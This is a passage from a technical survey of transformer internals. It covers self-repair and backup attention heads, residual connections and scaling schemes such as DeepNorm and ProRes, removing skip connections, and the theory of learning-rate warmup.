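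*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) suggested dropout as a possible cause of the redundancy it found in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Several attention heads, called name movers, copy her name to the output. Disabling all of them reduced the difference between the logits for the two names by only 5%, because other heads took over. The eight most important of these are known as backup name movers.

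Later measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* confirmed how much these backups matter. Removing the three main name movers changed the difference between the logits by 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. The paper also introduced a way to find backup heads by measuring how much more damage ablating each head does once the main heads are gone. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

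#### Repair without dropout

Dropout can prepare a network to lose the kind of part that is dropped during training. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) drops whole layers during training, and a higher dropout rate helps when many layers are later removed. Ordinary dropout zeroes scattered individual activations, so it prepares a network less directly for losing a whole attention head.

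McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout, as it completed factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

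This shows that backups can form without dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened those in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that a similar effect, which they called "natural dropout", might occur in networks trained without it. Gradient steps may sometimes break a component during training, and a network with backups would then lose less performance. They did not test this idea.

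#### Repair by normalization

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to single attention heads and ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to that logit directly:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Heads in the later layers of many models showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

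Part of the repair came from the final normalization. A useful head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream vector shorter. The normalization then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·Δdirect effect

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head adds 0.5, and the divisor falls by enough to make S/S′ = 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the lost contribution. No backup is involved.

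Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, though they treated the figure as rough. They traced another part of this self-repair to a few neurons that normally work against the head. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

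#### Counterweights that were already active

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of self-repair works like that neuron, and that the network does not switch on a backup when something breaks. In their true-or-false task, they weakened the main signal for the answer in steps and measured how much each later unit contributed at every dose λ, where 1 is the intact model and 0 removes the difference between true and false. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

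E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes without the main signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped.

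This can also explain why backup heads look inactive in an intact model. If own = 2 and γ = −2, the unit contributes nothing when λ = 1 but contributes 2 when λ = 0. Ablating it in the intact model would make it look inactive, although it responds to the main signal in the same way before and after the damage. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

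In the true-or-false task, normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures measure different things, because Ahmad and colleagues mostly replaced the signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting a head does. They also studied only one task in depth and chose units whose output weights point to words about truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

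Whole layers can act in a similar way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote in five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The outputs of neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during pretraining.

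The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, since both architectures include it. Dropout could have this effect by hiding different entries of the two outputs, so that they cannot cancel exactly. But the families differ in many other ways, and nobody tested the suggestion. If it is right, dropout discourages one kind of correction between layers, although GPT-2 still has backup heads. Liu and colleagues' Pythia models differ only in dropout, so measuring both self-repair and the correction between layers in each would be a much better test.

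#### Less repair in larger models

Self-repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the name task to compare Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They divided the response to an ablation into three parts:

harm = D − R − B − N

D is the ablated heads' contribution to the difference between the two names' logits. R is the reduction in suppression from heads that normally suppress the answer, B is the change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from R, 0.51 from B and 0.14 from N.

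A fair comparison takes each model at the point where it has lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest Pythia model made up for all of that loss, while in the largest about 0.38 of the 0.5 was not recovered. One reason is that the smallest model's suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the answer's lead, while the largest model's subtract only 0.2, so the largest has less suppression to release. Other attention heads also responded much more weakly in the larger models.

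The same difference affects compression. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at low precision, using deliberately poor settings, the heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the output fell by only 0.54. A larger model's output would probably have fallen more from similar damage. A small model's tolerance of missing or damaged heads is therefore a poor predictor of a larger model's tolerance.

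## Residual connections and residual scaling

Residual connections, or skips, add each layer's input to its output. An attention head's output is therefore only one term in a sum, which partly explains why a transformer can still work after losing a head. Constants that scale the terms help training and can be merged into the weights afterwards, but trained transformers still depend on the sum.

### Why signals grow with depth

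Write a residual layer as x + F(x), where F is the branch, such as an attention layer or an MLP. If the branch's output has c times the variance of the stream and is nearly uncorrelated with it, the variances add. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, give the resulting rule for a network without normalization:

q(ℓ+1) = (1 + c)·q(ℓ)

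Here q(ℓ) is the variance at layer ℓ, and c is the ratio of the variance each branch adds to the variance already in the stream. If c = 1, 100 layers multiply the variance by 2^100, or about 10^30. Multiplying every branch's output by 1/√100 reduces c to 1/100, so 100 layers multiply the variance by (1 + 1/100)^100, or about 2.7. In a deep network with L layers, scaling each branch by 1/√L keeps the total growth near this value.

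Without the skips, each layer multiplies the variance by c alone. With common nonlinear units c is below 1, so the variance shrinks instead of growing. If c is 0.5, only about 10^−30 of the variance remains after 100 layers.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, explain the growth by counting paths. Two linear branches in a row give

x + F₁x + F₂x + F₂F₁x

which has four terms, one for each way of passing through or around the branches. With n branches there are 2^n paths. Dherin and Munn trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different fixed multipliers on the branches. The table shows accuracy in percent.

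| Branch multiplier | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with batch normalization | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 1, without normalization | 85.2 | Failed | Failed |
| 1/√n, without normalization | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
| 1/n, without normalization | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |

A multiplier of 1/n is safe but makes the branches very weak. By the variance rule, 1,000 such branches together would raise the starting variance by only about 0.1%. The networks with 1,000 blocks had half as many channels as the others, so their lower accuracy is not due to depth alone.

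Normalizing each branch's input also slows the growth, because the branch's output no longer grows with the stream. If each of 100 branches adds one unit of variance, the stream's variance rises from 1 to 101. The last branch adds only 1% of the variance already there, so normalization has much the same effect as scaling down the branch's output.

### Scaling methods and what they leave behind

Fixup controls growth by adjusting the starting weights. In a network with L branches of m layers each, it starts the last layer of every branch at zero and multiplies the other layers' starting weights by L^(−1/(2m−2)). For 100 branches of two layers, the factor is 0.1. Fixup also gives each branch a learned multiplier and adds a few learned biases. These parameters remain in the trained network as constants.

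SkipInit and ReZero put one learned number on each branch:

x → x + α·F(x)

In both methods α normally starts at zero, so every block initially passes its input on unchanged. The gradient for the branch's weights is proportional to α, so the first training step can change only α, and the branch's weights start to change once α is nonzero.

LayerScale uses a separate learned number for each channel of the stream:

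x → x + λ ⊙ F(LN(x))

The entries of λ start small, for example at 0.00001 in some deep image transformers. The image encoders in *DuoJEPA* (2026), a system that translates between image and text embeddings, have learned scale vectors of this form.

Like batch normalization, these multipliers fold into the linear layer before them, which is the last one in the branch. If that layer computes Wh + b, then

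λ ⊙ (Wh + b) = (diag(λ)·W)·h + λ ⊙ b

In a transformer, λ can be folded into the output matrix of the attention layer or MLP because λ is the same for every input, unlike the gates in FeatureGate.

Comparing layers by the size of their weights can mislead unless these constants are first folded into the weights. A branch with a gain of 0.01 adds a hundredth of what the same output weights would add with a gain of 1.

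#### A factor on the skip

DeepNorm scales the skip instead of the branch. It is for transformers that normalize after the addition (Post-LN) and not before each branch (Pre-LN), as GPT-2 does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, give its rule for a model with N blocks:

x → LN(αx + F(x)), with α = (2N)^(1/4) and β = (8N)^(−1/4)

The number β multiplies the starting values of certain matrices in the branches, including the value and output matrices in attention. The forward pass does not use it. With 32 blocks, α is about 2.83 and β is 0.25.

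The fourth roots come from limiting how much one training step can change the model's output. Each sublayer (an attention layer or an MLP) contributes a change proportional to (β/α)², and N blocks have 2N sublayers. With 32 blocks, the sum of (β/α)² over all sublayers is 64 × (0.25/2.83)² = 0.5, and it is the same for any other number of blocks.

DeepNorm's α stays in the forward pass, but it also folds. Layer normalization ignores the overall scale of its input, so dividing everything inside it by α changes nothing:

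LN(αx + F(x)) = LN(x + F(x)/α)

The factor 1/α then folds into the branch's output weights and bias, multiplying them by 0.35 in a network with 32 blocks. The equality is only approximate if the small constant ε in the normalization stays the same. Replacing ε with ε/α², which is ε/8 for 32 blocks, makes it exact.

| Method | What it sets at the start | What remains at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixup | Smaller weights inside each branch, zeros in its last layer | Learned multipliers, which fold, and biases |
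| SkipInit, ReZero | α = 0 for each branch | One constant per branch, which folds |
| LayerScale | Small λ for each channel | One constant per channel, which folds |
| DeepNorm | α on the skip, starting weights multiplied by β | α, which folds as 1/α; nothing of β |

The right factor depends on whether the network reuses its blocks. Looped transformers run the same blocks several times, so a training step adds up the gradients from every pass and changes every pass, and its total effect can be much larger. For these networks, Li and colleagues replaced the fourth roots in DeepNorm's formulas with square roots, which gives α = 8 and β = 0.0625 for 32 block applications. This lowered the validation loss whenever blocks ran more than once, and made almost no difference when each ran only once.

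Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, object that DeepNorm relies on the initial weights, which change over long training. They focus on vanishing gradients. Normalizing the sum of two equally large signals shrinks the skip connection's contribution by a factor of √2, and the gradient flowing back through the skip connection shrinks by the same factor. Over 64 sublayers, the gradient falls to about one four-billionth of its original size.

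Chen and Wei's model, KEEL, sets the skip factor to the number of sublayers and also normalizes each branch's input. By the same calculation, 64 of these sublayers keep 99% of the gradient. KEEL trained stably with more than 1,000 sublayers. Its large skip factor can be folded in the same way as DeepNorm's.

### Scaling for only part of training

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining*, use multipliers that disappear before training ends. Their method, ProRes, multiplies the branch in layer l at step t by

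α(l, t) = min(t/(T·l), 1)

With T = 1,000, the first layer's multiplier reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and the tenth layer's after 10,000. In a 32-layer model, all the multipliers equal 1 after 32,000 of the 100,000 training steps, so the finished network is an ordinary transformer with no multipliers to fold into its weights.

The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens and measured perplexity on held-out text:

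| Model | 130 million parameters | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 14.67 | 12.36 | 10.32 |
| Pre-LN with ProRes | 14.30 | 11.74 | 9.86 |
| Post-LN | 14.84 | 12.74 | 11.62 |
| Post-LN with ProRes | 14.72 | 11.92 | 10.53 |
| DeepNorm | 14.57 | 12.38 | 10.32 |
| DeepNorm with ProRes | 14.45 | 11.97 | 10.09 |

In the largest Pre-LN model, ProRes lowered cross-entropy loss by about 0.046 and raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 43.4% to 45.0%. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rates for the models without ProRes and reused them with ProRes, so poor tuning of the baselines is unlikely to explain the gain. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss was higher with ProRes than without it at first, but lower later. This improvement kept growing after all the multipliers had reached 1, so the temporary scaling had a lasting effect on the weights.

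A separate experiment with 350-million-parameter models compared schedules over 60,000 steps. The temporary multipliers all reached 1 after 24,000 steps.

| Schedule | Perplexity, Pre-LN | Perplexity, Post-LN |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 15.21 | 16.83 |
| ProRes, early layers first | 14.43 | 15.12 |
| All layers together | 15.29 | Diverged |
| Late layers first | 15.65 | Diverged |
| Fixed at 1/√l throughout | 14.98 | 16.21 |
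| Starting at 1/√l, rising to 1 layer by layer | 14.80 | 15.48 |

A late layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, and Chen and colleagues argue that it learns better once those outputs have stabilized.

The last two rows show that a constant can affect learning even though it can be folded into the weights. A fixed multiplier of 1/√l does not limit what the network can compute, because output weights √l times as large would cancel it. The higher perplexity with the fixed multiplier must therefore come from training.

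In models with 12 to 120 layers, ProRes gave the lowest perplexity of the methods compared, and its lead widened with depth. Activations grew exponentially from layer to layer in ordinary Pre-LN models, while with ProRes their growth was closer to linear.

### Removing the skips from image networks

Some engineers want to remove the skip connection because it forces a chip to hold a block's input in memory until the block has finished. In image networks, they can sometimes do this without changing the function the network computes.

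Meng and colleagues do this in RMNet by sending a copy of the input through the block. Leaving aside batch normalization, a block computes x + W₂·ReLU(W₁x). They add rows to W₁ that copy x, and columns to W₂ that add the copy back:

W₂·ReLU(W₁x) + I·ReLU(Ix) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x) + x

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that x = 4, W₁ = 0.5 and W₂ = 2. The original block gives 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. The new one has two hidden values, 2 and 4, and gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8.

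ReLU preserves the copy of x only if x is not negative, since it would turn −4 into 0. ResNets meet this condition because they apply a ReLU after each addition. For other networks, Meng and colleagues give the copied channels a unit that leaves negative values unchanged. The rewriting doubles the parameters of a standard block, and the block still computes the sum, since some of its channels now carry the old input.

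In MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, neighbouring linear layers can be merged after the rewriting. The merged network has the layout of MobileNetV1, an older design without skips, and processed 27,712 images per second, up from 19,076. Training with skips gave it better weights than training without them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 70.6%, while a MobileNetV1 trained directly reached 68.8%.

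#### Gradual removal and distillation

In *TAILOR* (2023), Weng, Marcano and colleagues removed skip connections from a trained network while retraining it. They kept one copy of the network fixed as a teacher and trained a second copy on both the correct labels and the teacher's outputs. Every three epochs, they removed one skip from the second copy, working from input to output. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

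| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 75.85% |
| All skips removed gradually | 75.36% |
| No skips from the start, with a teacher | 69.40% |
| No skips from the start, without a teacher | 58.36% |
| Residual distillation, 18% of skips kept | 76.08% |

Residual distillation, an earlier method by other researchers, trains a student network without skips using gradients from a teacher that has them. On CIFAR-100, Meng and colleagues list 78.4% for a 34-layer network trained this way and 78.6% for the ordinary ResNet. On ImageNet, however, the method's designers kept some of the skips in the student, so the score in the table is for a network that still has some.

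Weng and colleagues' method worked less well on deeper networks and harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, it matched or nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary ResNets with up to 44 layers but fell behind at greater depths. With 110 layers, it still reached 90.7%, compared with 26.0% for a network trained without skips from the start. None of their methods could train a speech recognition network without skips. When they instead split each long skip into several short ones, the network's word error rate on clear speech rose from 5.6% to 7.9%.

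### Why transformers are different

Meng and colleagues left transformers to future work, and their rewriting does not apply directly to them. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, asked whether an MLP of the same width could compute x + MLP(x) without a skip connection. They considered MLPs without biases, as in LLaMA, and left out normalization.

The gated MLPs in most current language models provably cannot reproduce the skip connection's contribution at any width. A gated MLP multiplies two quantities that both shrink with the input, so when a small input halves, the MLP's output falls to about a quarter, while the skip's contribution only halves. No choice of weights can make the two match for inputs near zero.

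With ordinary ReLU or GELU units, absorption is possible only for special weights that training would almost never hit exactly. A wider MLP can do it, because these units satisfy

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

A pair of units with opposite inputs can therefore carry a linear signal. For a stream with d dimensions, d extra hidden units are enough for almost all weights, provided that the MLP already has at least d. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and 3,072 hidden units in each MLP, so this would add 25% more hidden units. However, the proof does not cover MLPs with biases, which GPT-2 uses.

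In a Pre-LN model, an MLP that receives only LN(x) cannot reproduce the block's output, x + MLP(LN(x)), however wide it is. LN(x) is the same for x and 2x, but the block's output differs between the two inputs.

These results concern exact equality, so another MLP might still come close enough in practice. Attention is a bigger problem because it mixes the tokens together. Suppose each of two tokens takes 60% of its new vector from itself and 40% from the other. The difference between their vectors shrinks to a fifth at each layer, and after five layers only 0.03% is left. A skip adds each token's old vector to its new one, so the difference grows by 20% per layer instead.

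*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) reports that simply removing the skip around attention causes rank collapse, the loss of differences between tokens. *Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) found that attention in image transformers failed to train without its skip, while other parts still performed fairly well without theirs. Older convolutional networks also worked without skips.

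### Training transformers without skips

He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, were the first to train deep transformers with neither skips nor normalization. They prevented rank collapse with special starting weights, extra bias matrices in the attention layers and rescaling that depends on a token's position. Their models matched the training loss of standard transformers after about five times as much training. When they restored the skips but still left out normalization, the models trained as fast as standard transformers.

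*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* removed the skip connection around attention and recovered the lost training speed by limiting how much training changed the value and output matrices.

*Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) removed skip connections and chose starting weights to keep the gradient calculation well behaved. The models trained about as efficiently as ordinary ones, but the method worked less well beyond about 12 layers.

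In their 2026 work on quantization, Ji and colleagues extended this to language models with 24 layers. They used orthogonal starting matrices, which preserve the length of a vector up to a fixed scale, and an attention temperature that varies with depth. They also needed an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, because AdamW worked worse as the models got deeper. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, at full precision and with 8-bit weights and 6-bit activations.

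| Model | Optimizer | Full precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With skips | AdamW | 44.9% | 38.0% |
| With skips | KL Shampoo | 45.2% | 34.8% |
| Without skips | KL Shampoo | 43.5% | 41.4% |

At full precision, the model without skips scored 1.7 points lower than the best model. That is about a sixth of the best model's gain over guessing, which would score about 35% on these benchmarks. The model without skips also trained more slowly, at 1.70 steps per second compared with 4.77 for the model with skips and AdamW. Most of this slowdown came from the optimizer. With the faster Muon optimizer, the model without skips ran at 4.60 steps per second but ended with a higher loss.

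The models without skips do better at low precision because the models with skips developed a few very large activations, which a coarse scale represents badly. A skip passes an unusually large entry on unchanged, while a dense matrix spreads it over many entries.

All of these researchers trained new models without skip connections, so their results do not show whether retraining could remove the skip connections from an existing language model, as it removed layer normalization from GPT-2.

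### What depends on the residual stream

Folding a scaling constant into the weight matrices changes their entries but not each layer's contribution to the residual stream, apart from a common factor in some designs. Removing the skip connections makes each layer's output replace its input, whereas in an ordinary transformer the output is added to the stream.

Ablation also works differently without skips. Dherin and Munn cite earlier experiments in which removing single blocks from trained image networks with skips lowered performance gradually, while removing a layer from a network without skips was catastrophic. Setting a layer's output to zero in an ordinary transformer leaves the rest of the stream in place, but in a model without skips it erases all information about the input. The resulting damage would therefore be weak evidence of what that layer contributed.

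Direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds directly to a token's score, also depends on skip connections. It splits the final residual stream vector into the embedding and the outputs of all the layers. Without skips, the final vector is only the last layer's output, so earlier heads have no separate terms in it to measure.

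## Learning-rate warmup and what the optimizer leaves in the weights

Warmup leaves nothing in the trained model to fold, ablate or delete. The schedule usually raises the learning rate in a straight line:

η(t) = η_peak · t/W for the first W steps

After warmup ends at step W, the learning rate stays at its peak or declines. Warmup can therefore affect the finished network only by changing the weights that training reaches.

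### How curvature limits the step size

Take a single weight w with the loss L = ½hw², where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is hw, so a gradient step gives

w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/h. The learning rate must therefore stay below 0.02 when the curvature is 100 and below 0.1 when it is 20. At a curvature of 100, a learning rate of 0.05 multiplies the weight by −4 at every step, so its magnitude grows without bound. At a curvature of 20, the same learning rate multiplies the weight by zero, so it reaches the minimum in one step.

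The loss has a different curvature in each direction of weight space. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits how large the learning rate can be. If the sharpness falls from 100 to 20 early in training, a learning rate of 0.05 is too large at first but safe later.

Crossing the limit does not always ruin a real network, because its curvature changes as the weights move. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, describe this with two equations from earlier theory:

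x ← (1 − ηλ)x, λ ← λ + η(a − bx²)

Here x is the distance from a reference point along the sharpest direction, λ is the sharpness, a is the rate at which the sharpness changes when x is zero, and b is positive. When the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ, x grows and the loss rises. Once x² is larger than a/b, the sharpness starts to fall, and it may fall far enough to make training stable again. If η is much too high, the loss diverges before that can happen. During a slow warmup, η exceeds 2/λ only by small margins, so these periods of instability stay mild.

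### Why early steps need to be small

#### Adam's early averages

Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

−η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark corrections for averages that start at zero, and ε is a small constant. An older explanation of warmup is that v̂ is unreliable at first because it is estimated from only a few batches. Some weights then take steps that are far too large, and warmup shrinks these steps until the averages settle.

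Kalra and Barkeshli dispute this. They found the same instability when every step used the whole dataset, which leaves no sampling noise. They argue that Adam's division by √v̂ changes the curvature that matters for stability. When a weight's first gradients are close to zero, Adam divides its update by a number close to zero, which makes the rescaled loss extremely sharp. In their small networks, the rescaled sharpness started between about 100,000 and 1,000,000.

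They then tried starting v at the square of the first gradient instead of zero. They describe this as an automatic warmup that multiplies the learning rate by √(1 − β₂ᵗ), where β₂ sets how slowly v changes. With β₂ = 0.999, the factor is 0.03 at step 1, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The change improved training, but that fits both explanations. Random starting values of the same overall size also helped, although they carry no information about any particular weight's gradient. The benefit must therefore have come largely from shorter early steps rather than better estimates.

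Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, found a different problem in the correction to m. It assumes that successive gradients agree. If they are random and independent, it lengthens early steps by a factor of

√((1 + β₁ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ))

where β₁ sets how slowly m changes. With β₁ = 0.9, the factor is 4.4 at step 1 and 1.4 at step 10. To see how much this matters, they trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters using an optimizer whose updates have a constant size for a given learning rate. Warmup still helped, so overlong updates are only part of the explanation.

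#### High curvature at the start

Kalra and Barkeshli measured sharpness in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. In some networks, sharpness fell early in training even without warmup, and a longer warmup mainly gave it more time to fall. In others, it tended to rise, and the growing learning rate repeatedly pushed it back down. Normalization affects which of these happens. Under plain gradient descent, standard transformers started with low sharpness, but transformers without the final layer normalization started with high sharpness. With Adam, the rescaled sharpness started high in both kinds of transformer.

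Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, connect curvature to the loss itself:

curvature ≤ H₀ + H₁·(L − L*)

The curvature at loss L is at most H₀ + H₁(L − L*), where L* is the lowest possible loss and H₀ and H₁ are constants. If H₀ = 20 and H₁ = 10, the curvature can be as high as 100 when the loss is 8 above its minimum, but only 20 at the minimum. The safe learning rate, 2 divided by the maximum curvature, therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.1 as the loss falls. This bound has been proved for several simple networks. In language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, estimated curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss for much of early training.

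In their 70-million-parameter model, this phase covered about 20% of the total fall in loss. Curvature then began to rise, at the same loss for every learning rate and initialization they tried. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, proved that under a similar condition warmup speeds up gradient descent, in some special cases by a factor proportional to the number of steps.

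Both groups measured curvature while training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, unlike Adam, does not rescale the update for each weight separately. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about models trained with Adam.

#### Sudden changes in activations

Kosson and colleagues measured how much one update changes a layer's outputs on the same inputs:

relative change = ‖Δy‖/‖y‖

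Early in training, the gradients from different examples point in similar directions, so their effects add up. A hundred changes of 0.01 move an output by 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically by only 0.1 if their signs are random. A weight update of the same size can therefore change the activations much more at the start of training than later.

Kosson and colleagues tested how much warmup still helped when the optimizer had more control over its steps. When each update turned a unit's weight vector by an angle that depended only on the learning rate, warmup helped less but still helped, and the activations still changed a lot at first. Shrinking the updates whenever the gradients pointed in similar directions removed the benefit of warmup, but the final loss was slightly worse. The most successful version combined the fixed angles with stronger momentum, which spreads each gradient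 over more steps, and its best run used no warmup. They still recommended a short warmup in practice because their experiments were small.

These explanations overlap, since long steps, steep curvature and agreement between gradients all make an early update have a larger effect than a later one. Curvature can also change without any change in the network's function. For example, if normalization cancels the size of a weight vector, doubling the vector divides its curvature by four.

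### Replacing warmup

Several newer methods control the early steps in another way. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, split each weight matrix inside the optimizer:

W = diag(γ_row) · Ŵ · diag(γ_col)

The matrix Ŵ keeps a fixed overall size, and the learned gains γ scale its rows and columns. The learning rate therefore directly sets how far each step turns Ŵ, starting with the first. In a language model with 181 million parameters, leaving out warmup lowered the final loss because the early steps no longer ran at a reduced rate. The model only ever stores W, the product of Ŵ and the gains, so this method leaves nothing to fold either. Hägele and colleagues suspect that extremely large models trained with Adam may still need a short warmup.

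*Taming Curvature* (2026) describes a way to reduce the curvature instead of the step size. Its LLaMA-style models start with fewer layers and gain more during training, since shallower networks have lower curvature. With no warmup and the same peak learning rate, they converged about as well as a model with 2,000 warmup steps. Alimisis and colleagues derived the learning rate from the loss, with one setting to tune, and matched the results of a tuned linear warmup.

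Training therefore needs some control over its early steps, but the control does not have to be a warmup schedule.

### How long warmup should last

Kalra and Barkeshli found that final performance depended mainly on the peak learning rate. At a given peak, a longer warmup added little unless training was close to failing. On this view, warmup helps mostly by making a higher peak possible.

Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found a larger effect of warmup length in language models with 60 to 350 million parameters. At low peak rates, little or no warmup was enough. At high peak rates, the best warmup length grew with the length of training. Their best runs of 128,000 steps warmed up for 30,000 to 50,000 steps, or 23% to 39% of the total. The best warmup was often far longer than the shortest one that avoided failure, so stability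 alone does not explain these lengths. In one pair of stable runs, the run with the longer warmup was worse at first but overtook the other after both warmups had ended.

A quadratic loss can produce the same reversal. Suppose the peak learning rate is 0.019. In a direction with curvature 100, each step at the peak rate multiplies the remaining error by −0.9, so the error shrinks by only 10%. A single step at a rate of 0.01, about halfway through warmup, removes all of it. In a direction with curvature 5, a step at the peak rate removes 9.5% of the error and a step at 0.01 removes only 5%. A long warmup therefore slows progress in the flat direction, but it removes the error in the steep direction, which would shrink slowly at the peak rate.

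Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula to the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warmup lengths for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. The loss was on average 0.0016 higher than with the best warmup length tested. Common rules of thumb did noticeably worse: the loss was 0.014 higher with a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps and 0.013 higher with a warmup of 10% of training. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup, but adding a final decay mostly preserved the ranking of warmup lengths.

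These long warmups do not contradict Hägele and colleagues' result, because that optimizer fixes the size of the weights, which changes what the learning rate controls. The best warmup length depends on the optimizer and the peak learning rate.

### Learning rates for wider models

Engineers often tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. The Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), a popular set of rules for this, divides Adam's learning rate for the hidden layers by m when the network becomes m times as wide. In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that the assumptions behind this division hold only briefly at the start of training, and that for the rest of training it is weight decay that lets the learning rate transfer between widths.

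Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is its strength. Gradient steps tend to lengthen the weights and decay shortens them, until the two balance. For a K × C matrix trained with AdamW, the balance is at about

‖W‖ ≈ √(KC·η/λ)

and the size of each step relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). Suppose that a network becomes four times as wide. μP divides η by 4, and the version of weight decay that works best in practice multiplies λ by 4. At the start, the wider network's relative steps are half as large as the narrow network's. In balance they are equally large, because ηλ has not changed. The wider network has in effect gone through an extra warmup, and Kosson, Welborn and colleagues could largely replace μP's scaling with a stronger explicit one.

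In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard setup that lowers every layer's learning rate with width. They found that most of μP's advantage came from keeping the embedding layer's rate high. This finding concerns a different layer from the earlier one, so both can be true. Kalra and Barkeshli also note that warmup lowers the sharpness to a level set by the peak rate, which makes differences in the initial sharpness of the output layer negligible.

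According to the balance formula, the optimizer settings also affect the size of the trained weights. A typical weight ends up with a size of about √(η/λ), which is 0.1 for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, but 0.05 if λ is 0.4. The formula assumes a steady learning rate, so it is less exact when the rate decays to zero at the end of training. Where normalization or a learned gain cancels the scale of a matrix, the size of its weights may depend more on the training settings than on the function the matrix computes.

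### A different function or the same one sooner?

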